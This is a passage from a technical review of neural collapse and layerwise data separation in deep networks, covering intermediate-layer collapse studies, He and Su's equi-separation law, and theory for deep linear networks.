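Galanti and colleagues define the effective depth of a network as the first layer at which the nearest-class-mean rule misclassifies at most a small fraction ε of the training images. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks of various depths with cross-entropy loss. One series of networks, trained on CIFAR-10, had 400 channels in every layer. In every network in this series with at least eight hidden layers, the rule classified about 100% of the training images correctly from the eighth layer onward.

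Making the networks deeper hardly changed the effective depth on MNIST, fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. At least by this measure, a deeper network therefore completes the separation at about the same layer as a shallower one and has more collapsed layers after that. This agrees with the GDV curves of Schilling and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) looked for all four properties in the intermediate layers. They trained networks with squared-error loss on MNIST, fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each dataset, they used a fully connected network with 10 hidden layers of width 1,024, a convolutional network with 20 layers of 128 channels, and a ResNet with 18 to 50 layers.

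They had to adapt the definitions. They count a layer as collapsed if the variance within classes is less than about 20% of the total variance, or equivalently if the trace ratio is below 0.25. The four points at ±0.5 and ±1.5 in the first section are exactly at this threshold, which is a far weaker condition than SSw → 0. For the third property, they compare the directions spanned by the class means with the input directions that the next weight matrix amplifies most.

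In the networks that collapsed at the end, Rangamani and colleagues found that from some layer onward, every layer met the threshold. The class means came closest to a simplex near the output and were less even in the first collapsed layers, especially in the convolutional networks. The alignment between means and weights was also strongest in the collapsed layers. In the ResNets, this alignment peaked just before each addition and was weaker inside the blocks.

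One of their experiments tests whether the collapsed layers need to learn anything. They trained only the lower layers of the 10-layer network and fixed the weights of the rest in the shape of a simplex. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy on MNIST or fashion-MNIST, but fixing any of layers 2 to 6 as well did. For a hidden layer of width 1,024, the fixed matrix is

√(1024/1023) × (I − 11ᵀ/1024),

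where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. It subtracts the average of the entries from each entry and multiplies the result by about 1.0005. Apart from normalisation and ReLU, then, the fixed hidden layers left the representation almost as it was. Six trained layers were enough for these two datasets, and the four above them had little left to do.

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, tracked separately how the classes tighten and how their means are spaced. They trained a fully connected network with six layers of width 4,096, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on the same four datasets and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. The loss was again squared error. They repeated the experiments with two other activation functions and found largely the same behaviour.

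Measured by D/K, the variation within classes fell steadily through the shallower layers and then levelled off, so nearly all of the decrease occurred well before the output. If each layer reduced the variation by a constant factor, as in He and Su's law, there would be no such plateau. The angles between class means kept approaching those of a simplex through the deeper layers. The nearest-class-mean rule also kept improving for some layers after the variation levelled off, probably because the means were still moving apart.

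On harder datasets, the rule matched the network's output only at later layers. On MNIST and SVHN, the two agreed on all the training images from a fairly shallow layer onwards, but on CIFAR-100 only in the final layers. This is consistent with the late clustering that Doimo and colleagues found on ImageNet, and it may explain why studies on MNIST give the impression that separation happens early.

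CIFAR-100 was also an exception to the plateau. Parker and colleagues found no significant decrease in D/K during training on it, only noise. Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, later trained the same kind of six-layer network on CIFAR-100 with the same loss and weight decay. D/K at the last hidden layer fell from 48.1 before training to 0.0013 at the end, and it also fell with depth. The exception was therefore probably due to some detail of the training, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, rather than to the 100 classes.

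*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest representations usually vary less within classes than intermediate ones do, but don't reach exact collapse.

Some networks hardly collapse at all. While looking for training settings that produced collapse, Rangamani and colleagues found two convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and fashion-MNIST, in which the variance within classes stayed high until the last layer. The class means didn't form a simplex, and the nearest-class-mean rule didn't separate the classes in the intermediate layers. Their main results come from settings chosen to produce collapse, so they show that intermediate collapse is possible in all three designs but not how common it is in ordinary training.

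### Corrupted labels and test images

Galanti and colleagues replaced some of the training labels with random ones to test whether fitting them takes more layers. On CIFAR-10, with ten convolutional layers of 400 channels and ε = 0.02, corrupting 10% or 25% of the labels raised the effective depth from 5 to 6. On MNIST, with 50 channels and ε = 0.01, corrupting only 2% of the labels raised it from 5 to 10, the full depth of the network.

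The last hidden layer still separated the training images by nearest class mean, including those with wrong labels. Collapse at the end of a network is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything that applies to new images. The layer at which collapse begins is more informative. Waagen and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels also supports this. Galanti and colleagues also noticed that the nearest-class-mean rule in intermediate layers tended to be more resilient to corrupted labels than the network itself, as one would expect if wrong labels mainly affect the later layers.

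They turned this into a bound on the test error. Roughly, if the network's effective depth is smaller than the depth needed to fit the data after a fraction p of the labels in one half are corrupted, the test error should be at most (1 + α)p, where α is a small allowance. The argument assumes, among other things, that the network's mistakes are uniformly distributed. They report bounds of 0.1 for MNIST, 0.2 for fashion-MNIST and 0.66 for a 16-layer CIFAR-10 network, compared with measured test errors of 0.0075, 0.0996 and about 0.27. However, they say that they set α = 1 but add only p to the estimate, where their formula calls for 2p. Using 2p would double the bounds, and the third would exceed 1, making it uninformative. The relation between corrupted labels and effective depth doesn't depend on this bound.

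Most of the evidence for collapse comes from the images that the network was trained on:

| Study | Measured on training images | Measured on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Papyan and colleagues | Variation within classes, spacing of means | Agreement of the network with the nearest-class-mean rule |
| Galanti and colleagues | Variation within classes, accuracy of the rule | The same two measures |
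| Rangamani and colleagues | All four properties | Accuracy of the rule |
| Parker and colleagues | Variation within classes, spacing of means, agreement with the rule | None |

In the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, the disagreement between the network and the rule approached zero on test images, but the two can agree and both be wrong. Their VGG network for ImageNet classified only 50.12% of the test images correctly at the end of training. Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of their 21 pairings, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of about 0.35 percentage points. However, DenseNet's test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.04% to 62.38%.

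Galanti and colleagues found that making a network deeper strengthened collapse on both training and test images. But collapse on test images can still be incomplete. The 16-layer CIFAR-10 network had a test error of about 27%, and the error would have been close to zero if the test images had collapsed onto the correct class means.

### Collapse without classes

In regression the network predicts numbers, so there are no classes to collapse. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, define a collapsed layer more generally as one that contains information only about the target. In classification, each label can be written as a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. After centring, these K lists form a simplex, which is also the geometry of the class means in a collapsed classifier. A collapsed regression layer should likewise have the geometry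 of its targets.

For a target made up of t numbers, the first condition is that almost all the variance lies in t directions. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's representations and the columns of U are its t main directions, then

1 − Tr(UᵀΣU)/Tr(Σ)

should be close to zero. The part of the representation in those directions should also match the target, up to rotation and scale, and the next layer's weights should respond mainly to the same directions. Finally, a linear function of the layer's representation should predict the target almost as well as the whole network does. This last condition is the counterpart of linear separability.

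Rangamani and Unal tested eight-layer fully connected networks on simulated robot control and two ResNets on images. One ResNet predicted speed and steering angle in a driving simulator, and the other predicted people's ages from photographs of their faces. The conditions all held at once in several layers near the output, so the answer was linearly readable before the last layer in these networks too. In another dataset, the target was four nearly identical running times of the same program, and the collapsed layers used one direction instead of four.

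The linear prediction errors were compared with the network's training error. The driving network also shows that good predictions do not require collapse. It collapsed with a weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) of 0.005, but not with a tenth of that or less, even though its training and test losses were both low. Whether collapse is the best possible solution is a separate mathematical question, and the known proofs for deep layers don't cover every case.

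### A measure of variability that rises

Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto found a kind of within-class variability that increases while the ordinary measure of collapse falls. They trained six-layer fully connected networks on four datasets, with ten random starts each, and took all measurements on training images.

Their measure is based on which hidden units vary together. For one class and one layer, they calculate the correlation between every pair of units over the images of that class. The result is a network of links between units, which they call a connectome by analogy with brain imaging. They then remove the links from weakest to strongest and record the strength of each link whose removal splits the connectome into more pieces. They sort these strengths into a list, and the distance between two connectomes is the average squared difference between their lists.

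To measure variability within a class, they divide its images into two random halves and calculate the distance between the halves' connectomes. At the last hidden layer, the averages before and after training were:

| Dataset | D/K | Distance between halves of a class (× 10⁻⁴) | The same, divided by the distance between different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 0.7 → 59 | 0.01 → 0.72 |
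| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 0.7 → 169 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 1.0 → 59 | 0.03 → 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 4.7 → 68 | 0.11 → 0.28 |

After training, two halves of the same MNIST class differed almost three quarters as much as two different classes did. The increase in variability grew with depth, starting at the third layer, or at the fourth on CIFAR-100.

These results don't conflict with neural collapse, because correlations ignore scale. Suppose two units have an average activation of 5 for some class, and on each image they are either both 1 above it or both 1 below. Their correlation is 1. If training shrinks the deviations to 0.01, the variance falls by a factor of 10,000 but the correlation is still 1. D/K measures the size of the remaining deviations relative to the distances between class means, whereas the connectome describes their pattern. The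 deviations can therefore become tiny while their pattern becomes less consistent from one half of the class to the other. This may happen because, once most images of a class have nearly identical representations, a few unusual images determine the correlations, which then depend on which half those images fall into. Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto did not test this explanation.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, had already argued that the apparent collapse of the last layer hides fine-grained structure within classes. That finding is distinct from the unstable correlations, but both concern deviations that count as negligible under D/K.

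On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance between the connectomes of different classes instead fell early in training and rebounded in the terminal phase, ending above its initial value only in the last two layers. The connectomes were also far from equidistant, unlike the class means in a simplex.

Much of this rebound comes from units that are silent for a class, meaning they output zero for every image in it. Such a unit has no variance within the class, so its correlations are undefined, and Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto set them to zero. By the end of training, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were silent for an average class, depending on the dataset, and the silent units differed between classes. When the researchers kept only units that were silent for fewer than 20% of the classes, the distance between classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 ended close to its initial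 value. The variability within classes still rose, to 63 times its initial value on MNIST and 47 times on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, only 161 of the 4,096 units met this criterion, too few for a reliable result. Activation functions that never output exactly zero would avoid the problem, but all of these networks used ReLU.

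## He and Su's law of data separation

He and Su measured the separation fuzziness D at every layer of a trained network and found that each layer reduces it by about the same factor. If D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw inputs and Dₗ the fuzziness after hidden layer l, their law is

Dₗ ≈ ρˡ D₀,

where the decay ratio ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every layer of a given network. They call this the law of equi-separation. It is a pattern they observed in experiments, and they did not derive it from a theory of training.

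### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log Dₗ ≈ log D₀ + l log ρ.

Each layer adds the same amount, log ρ, to log D, so a plot of log D against the layer number is a straight line. The line slopes downwards because ρ is below 1, which makes log ρ negative. On a linear scale, D drops steeply and then seems to level off, because each layer removes the same proportion of a smaller amount.

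One of He and Su's networks has 20 layers, of which 19 are hidden and the last is the classifier. After training on Fashion-MNIST, its ρ was 0.818, so each hidden layer removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness. The half-life, meaning the number of layers it takes to halve D, is

ln 2 / ln(1/ρ) = 0.693 / 0.201 = 3.45.

At the last hidden layer, D is 0.818¹⁹ ≈ 0.022 times its initial value, or about 2% of it.

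The layers needn't have reduced D so evenly, since the overall reduction would be the same if 18 hidden layers left it unchanged and one divided it by 45. The regularity is hard to see in the representations themselves. When He and Su plotted the points of an 8-layer network along their two main directions of variation, the plots showed no quantitative pattern from layer to layer.

### Small networks on small images

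Most of the experiments use small networks and little data. He and Su shrank the Fashion-MNIST images to 10 × 10 pixels and used 100 from each of the ten classes. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with 100 units per hidden layer for 600 epochs, or passes through the training images. They put batch normalization before each ReLU to shift and rescale each unit's values to a standard mean and spread across a batch of images.

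They trained networks of three depths with three optimizers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum (which keeps some of the direction of earlier steps), and Adam (which adjusts the step size separately for each weight). The table gives the correlation between log D and the layer number. A correlation of −1 means that log D falls in a perfectly straight line.

| Optimizer | 4 layers | 8 layers | 20 layers |
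|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | −1.000 | −0.998 | −0.997 |
| SGD with momentum | −0.999 | −0.998 | −0.998 |
| Adam | −1.000 | −0.997 | −0.999 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because log D can correlate strongly with the layer number even when its rate of decline changes. If log D fell at a constant rate through the first half of a 20-layer network and about 1.4 times as fast through the second half, the correlation would still be −0.997. With an average ρ of 0.818, ρ would be about 0.84 in the first half and 0.79 in the second. The test is stricter for the 4-layer networks. If the middle of their three hidden layers reduced log D by twice as much as each of the others, the correlation would be −0.990, clearly weaker than the values in the table. The layers' contributions were therefore close to equal, though not exactly so.

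He and Su also selected the networks in the table for how well they followed the law. They tried seven learning rates for SGD, with and without momentum, and five for Adam, and each time kept the network that followed the law best at the end of training. The correlations therefore show how closely a network can follow the law, and a typical network may follow it less closely. But the law doesn't seem to need a finely tuned learning rate, since He and Su also found it in 9-layer networks trained with SGD at rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.

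He and Su also found the law on CIFAR-10, where they kept only one of the three colour channels and again shrank the images to 10 × 10 pixels. It also held for 32 × 32 images when they widened the hidden layers to 1,000 units. With 2,000 or 5,000 training images instead of 1,000, log D still fell linearly, but the half-life could be longer, which they attribute to the harder optimization problem. The half-life was much longer when five of the classes had 500 images each and the other five had only 100. They suggest that this may be due to minority collapse, in which the classifier's weights for the rare classes become nearly the same. When they calculated the fuzziness separately for each class, the law held for every class but was noisier for some.

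He and Su thank Hangyu Lin, Cheng Shi and Ben Zhou for reproducing their results. Shi and colleagues later treated the straight line as one of several cases, because networks that fit the training data perfectly can also have concave or convex curves, depending on the amount of noise and nonlinearity. Other recent work is less directly relevant to the law because it mostly uses different measures of separation.

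### Convolutional and residual networks

The line is less regular in the networks people use for images. He and Su tested several designs on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, mostly with images of 32 × 32 pixels. The designs included AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, and DenseNet161, a deep network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block.

| Network | D measured after each | Result |
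|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and VGG13, with changed filters and channel numbers | Layer | Law holds |
| VGG11, VGG13, VGG16 and VGG19, in a common configuration | Layer | Law holds approximately |
| VGG11 with no pooling and only one fully connected layer | Layer | Law holds with 64 channels on Fashion-MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10 |
| Small ResNets | Layer | Law doesn't hold |
| Small ResNets | Block | Law holds |
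| DenseNet161 | Block | Law holds |

The changes to AlexNet and VGG13 included larger, 5 × 5 filters. The changes were partly meant to suit the small images, but He and Su also say that changing the filter size and the number of channels can make the law clearer. In the stripped-down VGG11, they tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels and also varied the depth, filter size, pooling and image size. They conclude that in convolutional networks the law needs "a delicate balance among these factors". Even when the law held in this VGG11, D at the last layer was considerably higher than in the fully connected networks or the ordinary VGG.

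They think D may be the wrong measure for convolutional layers. One likely problem is that D treats every position in a channel as a separate coordinate. If two photographs show the same shoe in different places, a channel that detects shoes will respond at different positions, and D counts the difference as variation within the class. Pooling removes some of this variation, which may be partly why its presence matters.

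In the small ResNets, log D fell linearly only when He and Su took one measurement per block of two or three layers. They conclude that the block is the basic unit of a residual network. This is plausible because the layers inside a block hold only parts of the correction that the block adds to its input. But the freedom to choose the unit also makes the law easier to confirm. They found that blocks with more layers reduce D more, so we should expect equal contributions only from blocks of the same size. The law was less clear in ResNet18, which is deeper than these networks.

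He and Su also argue that if every layer makes a small and equal contribution, a few neurons in a single layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, so researchers should consider all the layers together. Their measurements don't establish this, because two layers can reduce D by the same factor while separating different classes. For example, one layer might separate shoes from clothes and another shirts from coats, and a few neurons might well explain the second distinction.

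### How the line forms during training

Before training, the values of D don't fall along a line, and D may even increase from layer to layer. Early in training, the lower layers get better at reducing D sooner than the upper ones. He and Su tracked the ratio of D after each layer to D before it in an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10, and the ratios for the lower layers settled first. They think the upper layers can catch up only when the lower layers have learned the features that the upper layers need.

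In the 20-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, the line appeared around epoch 100, with a correlation of −0.996. It then steepened as ρ fell, until the network converged. D at the last hidden layer settled only after epoch 400, so He and Su infer that the law appears before neural collapse. Each layer was thus reducing D by about the same factor well before the network had finished separating the classes.

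The classes in this network never collapsed very tightly. From epoch 100 onwards, D at the last hidden layer was roughly between 0.8 and 1.8 on the scale of He and Su's plot, which is about 0.08 to 0.18 when divided by the number of classes, K = 10. D/K reached 0.002 in the six-layer network that Enbar-Salo and Farias Sales Rocha Neto trained on Fashion-MNIST. The law therefore describes a gradual reduction in fuzziness that doesn't have to end in near-perfect collapse.

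### Depth and width

ρ depends on the network's depth, as well as on the dataset, the architecture and the length of training, so adding layers doesn't always improve separation, as it would if ρ stayed at 0.818. On Fashion-MNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than the 8-layer ones. He and Su explain that eight layers are enough for such a simple dataset and that more layers only make the network harder to optimize.

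They then compared networks of various depths on three datasets to find which gave the lowest D at the last hidden layer. The best depth was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, so it increased with the difficulty of the dataset, as one would expect. The exact depths have little practical value, because they come from networks of width 100 trained on 1,000 tiny images, and they minimise D on those same images. The earlier experiments with random labels showed that a low D on the training images needn't help with new ones, so the best depth for test accuracy could be different.

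Residual networks and transformers may not have the same limit on useful depth as plain fully connected networks. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reports on networks with depths from 2 to 34, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews. Three measures of collapse in the last layer improved with depth, although the transformer results leave out runs that failed to converge. The best depths of 6 to 12 therefore seem to reflect how hard it is to train plain fully connected networks, much as He and Su suggest, and may not apply to other designs.

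In those deeper networks, the measures improved roughly as a power of the depth. He and Su's law with a fixed ρ would predict faster improvement, because the final D would shrink exponentially with depth. If the law holds in these networks, ρ must be closer to 1 in deeper ones, so each layer reduces D by a smaller fraction.

The way ρ changes with depth conflicts with some of the earlier evidence. The 20-layer network with ρ = 0.818 still had about 24% of its initial D after seven hidden layers, and about 2% after 19. The 8-layer networks had a lower D after seven hidden layers, their last, than the 20-layer networks had after 19. On this evidence, the same layer reduces D much less in a deeper network. But in the experiments of Galanti and colleagues and of Schilling and colleagues, deeper networks separated the classes at about the same layers as shallower ones.

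Some of the conflict could come from the different measures, since D can keep falling after Galanti and colleagues' nearest-class-mean rule classifies every training image correctly. But this can't explain why a deeper network would have a much higher D at the seventh layer than a shallower one and yet reach perfect accuracy no later. The studies also used different network designs and amounts of data, and none measured both D and the accuracy of the nearest-class-mean rule in networks of several depths. Doing so would show whether adding layers makes separation more gradual or only continues it past the point where a shallower network ends.

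Width mattered less than depth in He and Su's experiments, provided the layers were wide enough. An 8-layer network with 20 units per layer separated the classes poorly. He and Su also compared three shapes of network and got better results when the lower layers had 1,000 units and the upper ones 100 than the other way round. They recommend keeping the width roughly constant or making the lower layers wider. This advice has the same weakness as the best depths, because it is based on how well the network separates its training images.

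### Equal layers and robustness

Would a network benefit from dividing the work equally? He and Su argue that an equal division makes its overall reduction in D least sensitive to small changes in the weights. Write m for the number of hidden layers and rₗ for the ratio of D after layer l to D before it. The whole network reduces D by the factor

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ = Dₘ / D₀.

Suppose that a disturbance of the weights adds the same small amount ε to every ratio. Multiplying out the new product gives

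(r₁ + ε)(r₂ + ε)…(rₘ + ε) = R + R (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₘ) ε + terms in ε² and higher powers.

For small ε, the change in R depends on the sum of the reciprocals 1/rₗ. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that the average of positive numbers is at least as large as the m-th root of their product, and that the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. Applied to the reciprocals, it gives

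(1/r₁ + … + 1/rₘ) / m ≥ (1/R)^(1/m).

The right-hand side is fixed for a given overall reduction R. The sum is therefore smallest, and R changes least, when all the ratios are equal, as the law describes.

For example, two layers with ratios of 0.2 and 0.2 give an R of 0.04, and so do two layers with ratios of 0.1 and 0.4. Adding 0.01 to each ratio raises R to 0.0441 in the first case and 0.0451 in the second. R rises more in the unequal network because adding 0.01 increases the ratio of its more effective layer by a tenth.

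The result depends on the assumption that every ratio changes by the same amount. If the disturbance instead raises every ratio by the same percentage, say 5%, then R rises to 0.0441 in both networks, and an equal division has no advantage. The layers might also differ in sensitivity. If the ratio of layer l changes by cₗε, then the relevant sum is c₁/r₁ + … + cₘ/rₘ. The same inequality shows that this sum is smallest when each rₗ is proportional to cₗ, so an equal division is best only if the layers are equally sensitive. A layer that is twice as sensitive as another should have twice the ratio, which means that it should do less of the separating.

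He and Su concede that a uniform disturbance is unlikely in practice. They point out that the law depends on batch normalization, which makes the layers more alike, so the assumption may be less unrealistic in the networks where the law holds. But they report no experiment in which they disturb the weights and measure the change in D. The proposition also concerns how well the network separates its training images, not how accurate it is on unusual or deliberately altered images. It gives a reason an equal division could be useful, but does not explain how training produces one.

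### Frozen training and test accuracy

He and Su also suggest that a network that follows the law will do better on new images. To test this, they trained two 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10. They trained all the layers of the first network together, as usual. In the second, they trained the first ten layers with the last ten frozen, then trained the last ten with the first ten frozen.

| | Ordinary training | Frozen training |
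|---|---|---|
| Correlation of log D with layer number | −0.997 | −0.971 |
| Training loss | 0.0021 | 0.0019 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 23.85% | 19.67% |

The difference between the correlations is larger than it seems. If the plot of log D were a line with a single bend halfway through the network, a correlation of −0.971 would mean that log D fell about three times as fast in one half as in the other, compared with about 1.4 times for −0.997. The two networks fitted the training images equally well, so training fit can't explain the gap of 4.18 percentage points in test accuracy.

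The departure from the law may not have caused the difference in test accuracy. Frozen training first fits the lower layers to ten upper layers with random weights, which might harm the features they learn regardless of how D changes. Both networks were also poor classifiers, as expected after training on 1,000 images of 10 × 10 pixels, since guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Differences between such weak networks may not carry over to good ones. He and Su also report only one network of each kind, so the comparison doesn't show how much test accuracy would vary between random starts.

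They also mention evidence against a close link, which is that some networks with good test performance don't follow the law. They say that training such networks further with adjusted settings can restore the law without reducing test performance, and sometimes improves that performance. A network might also follow the law and still perform badly. Training on random labels would be an easy way to test this, but they report no such experiment.

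In another experiment, He and Su fixed the weights of the first ten layers of a trained 20-layer network and trained five new layers on top of them. The law appeared within the five new layers, but the curve as a whole was quite different from that of a 15-layer network trained from scratch. Together with the frozen-training result, this suggests that layers reduce D at the same rate when they train together, but that separately trained parts of a network needn't share the same rate.

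In transfer learning, a network trained on one task supplies the lower layers for a second task. He and Su suggest using the law to decide how long to train on each task. Training would be well balanced when the lower and upper layers reduce D at about the same rate. He and Su don't test whether this improves accuracy on the second task.

### BERT and other transformers

The law failed most clearly on language. He and Su took BERT, a pretrained transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, and trained it further on 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable sentences from SST-2, a labelled collection of sentences from film reviews. Since BERT has one vector per token and D needs one per sentence, they tried two common solutions, using the vector of a special token at the start of the sentence and averaging all the token vectors. Neither gave a straight line. The choice mattered a good deal, since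 their plot of D covers six powers of ten for the first token and three for the average.

He and Su suggest that language models learn features of tokens in each layer, while the labels apply to sentences. A later law for next-token prediction avoids this mismatch by measuring how well each layer's features predict the next token. But BERT also differs from the image networks in having no batch normalization, on which the law seems to depend even for images. Most of BERT's training consisted of predicting missing words, so its lower layers had already learned features for that task before it was trained on sentiment labels. And with two classes instead of ten, D has only one term, which depends on the variation along a single direction, so D may fluctuate more. The experiment can't show which of these differences is responsible.

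Linear probes also make it seem less likely that class separation improves steadily through all the layers of a language model. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reports that probe accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers on SST-2 and two other datasets, one of news articles sorted by topic and one of questions sorted by type. The representations didn't become closely aligned with the vectors that the model uses to choose its output until the final layers. A probe and D can disagree, as the examples in the first section showed, so this result doesn't explain the shape of BERT's curve.

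The architecture may matter as well as the type of data. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) describes linear classifiers trained on the layers of a ResNet-50 and of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In ResNet-50, classes were more separable in later layers and later in training, as Alain and Bengio had reported. In the vision transformer, all layers became more separable early in training, but they did not keep improving steadily as they did in ResNet-50. This was true of versions with 4, 8 and 12 blocks. These results are for probe accuracy, and the law itself still needs to be tested on transformers trained to classify images, which would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of language.

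### Batch normalization and nonlinearity

Even for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, the law depends on batch normalization. Without it, He and Su found the networks difficult to optimize, and the law was often unclear even when optimization succeeded. The 20-layer network was the worst case, with values of D so high that the scale of their plot extends to a million, compared with 100 for the 4-layer and 8-layer networks.

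Riedi, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026), in *The Provable Unsupervised Learning Rule Known as Batch Normalization*, give a geometric account that may help explain this. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a hyperplane and a linear function of its input on the other. They show that the centring step in batch normalization makes every unit's hyperplane pass through the mean of the current batch, whatever the labels or the loss, so images usually lie on both sides of it. Without this step, all the images can lie on one side of a hyperplane, and the unit then either outputs zero for all of them or is linear on all of them. A layer with many such units has little nonlinearity. Batch normalization could therefore help give every layer a similar capacity to separate the classes, though Riedi and colleagues don't test He and Su's law.

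This explanation fits He and Su's view that the law depends on nonlinear activation functions. They reason that linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged, so most of the reduction must come from the nonlinear steps. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) finds a sharper contrast by measuring whether a flat boundary can separate one class from all the others. It studies a vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Each of the network's feedforward blocks contains a linear expansion followed by GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. None of the expansions lost any dimensions of its input, and in all 72,000 comparisons, a boundary that worked on one side of an expansion corresponded to one that worked on the other, so of the two steps, only GELU could change whether the classes were separable.

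D is less strict than that measure because some linear maps change D, as the shear in the first section did. A linear layer could therefore also lower D by shrinking the directions in which images of the same class differ, if those directions overlap with the line between the class means. So the claim that nonlinearity is crucial is an observation about the networks He and Su trained and doesn't follow from the definition of D. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a constant rate of decrease for a related measure in networks without activation functions.

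## Mathematical proofs of layer-by-layer separation

A deep linear network is a stack of weight matrices with no activation functions between them, so its output is W_L⋯W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the network can't separate two concentric rings. But because the weights multiply one another, the loss is non-convex, and gradient descent behaves in some of the complicated ways it does in ordinary networks. Theorists can also often work out exactly how the network's representation changes from layer to layer. For these reasons, much of the theory of layer-by-layer separation is about deep linear networks.

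A toy network shows the basic mechanism. Suppose each layer leaves activations unchanged along the directions in which the class means differ and multiplies them by 0.9 along all orthogonal directions. Because variance is a squared quantity, each layer multiplies the within-class scatter outside the class directions by 0.9² = 0.81, leaving 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 12% of it after ten layers. If all the within-class scatter lies outside the class directions, each layer multiplies the trace ratio by exactly 0.81, since the between-class scatter stays the same. The logarithm of the ratio therefore falls linearly with depth.

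Within-class scatter along the class directions remains. If a tenth of the scatter lies along these directions, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.12 ≈ 21% of the total remains after ten layers, and the curve levels off at 10%. The rate is therefore constant only if within-class variation is almost entirely separate from the class directions and every layer treats the same directions in the same way.

### Balanced layers and few active directions

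Gradient descent tends to share the work evenly among the layers of a linear network. In the simplest case there are two layers with one weight each, and the output is w₂w₁x. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product w₂w₁. With infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

dw₁/dt = −g w₂ and dw₂/dt = −g w₁.

The squares w₁² and w₂² then both change at the rate −2g w₁w₂, so their difference stays constant. If the weights start at the same size, they stay equal in size. For matrices, W_l W_lᵀ − W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} stays constant. When it is zero, the two layers are balanced, meaning that they have the same singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) and that the main output directions of one layer are the main input directions of the next. If the whole network stretches a direction by s, each of its L layers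 stretches it by s^(1/L).

Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, proved that most directions take no part in learning at all. In their setting, the hidden layers are as wide as the input, the loss is squared error, and the inputs are whitened, meaning that XXᵀ is the identity, where the columns of X are the training inputs. Each weight matrix starts as a small number ε times an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects. With K classes and width d, each hidden layer's weights after t steps have the form

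W_l(t) = U_l × [a block of size 2K × 2K, and ρ(t) times the identity on the other d − 2K directions] × V_lᵀ,

where U_l and V_l are fixed orthogonal matrices and V_{l+1} = U_l. All the learning happens in the small block. Elsewhere, the layer multiplies everything by

ρ(t) = ε(1 − ηλ)ᵗ,

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay.

An input direction produces no gradient if neither the correct labels nor the network's initial output depends on it. The labels depend on at most K directions, and so does the initial output, so at least d − 2K directions produce no gradient at any point in training. With ten classes and layers of width 1,000, learning is confined to 20 directions. Without weight decay, the other 980 keep the factor ε throughout training and correspond to the directions multiplied by 0.9 in the toy network. Weight decay shrinks the factor further, to about 37% of its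 initial value after 10,000 steps with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

### A constant rate of compression

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, used these properties to prove that each layer lowers the trace ratio by roughly the same factor. The factor is easiest to derive when there are n training images per class and all of them are perpendicular unit vectors. The smallest matrix that fits the labels exactly then has K nonzero singular values, all equal to √n. If the layers are balanced, each of them stretches the class directions by n^(1/(2L)) and multiplies most other directions by ε. The between-class scatter grows by n^(1/L) per layer and the within-class scatter changes by ε², so the trace ratio changes by about

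ε² / n^(1/L).

For a 6-layer network with three classes, ten images per class and ε = 0.3, this is 0.09/1.47 ≈ 0.06, so each layer removes about 94% of the remaining trace ratio.

The theorem doesn't require the images to be exactly perpendicular, but it makes four assumptions:

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The inputs are nearly orthonormal and have at least as many dimensions as there are images. Every squared length is within θ/(nK) of 1 and every inner product within θ/(nK) of 0, with θ below ¼. | The network may stretch some class directions more than others, so the rate can change with depth. With more images than dimensions, a linear network usually can't fit the labels exactly. |
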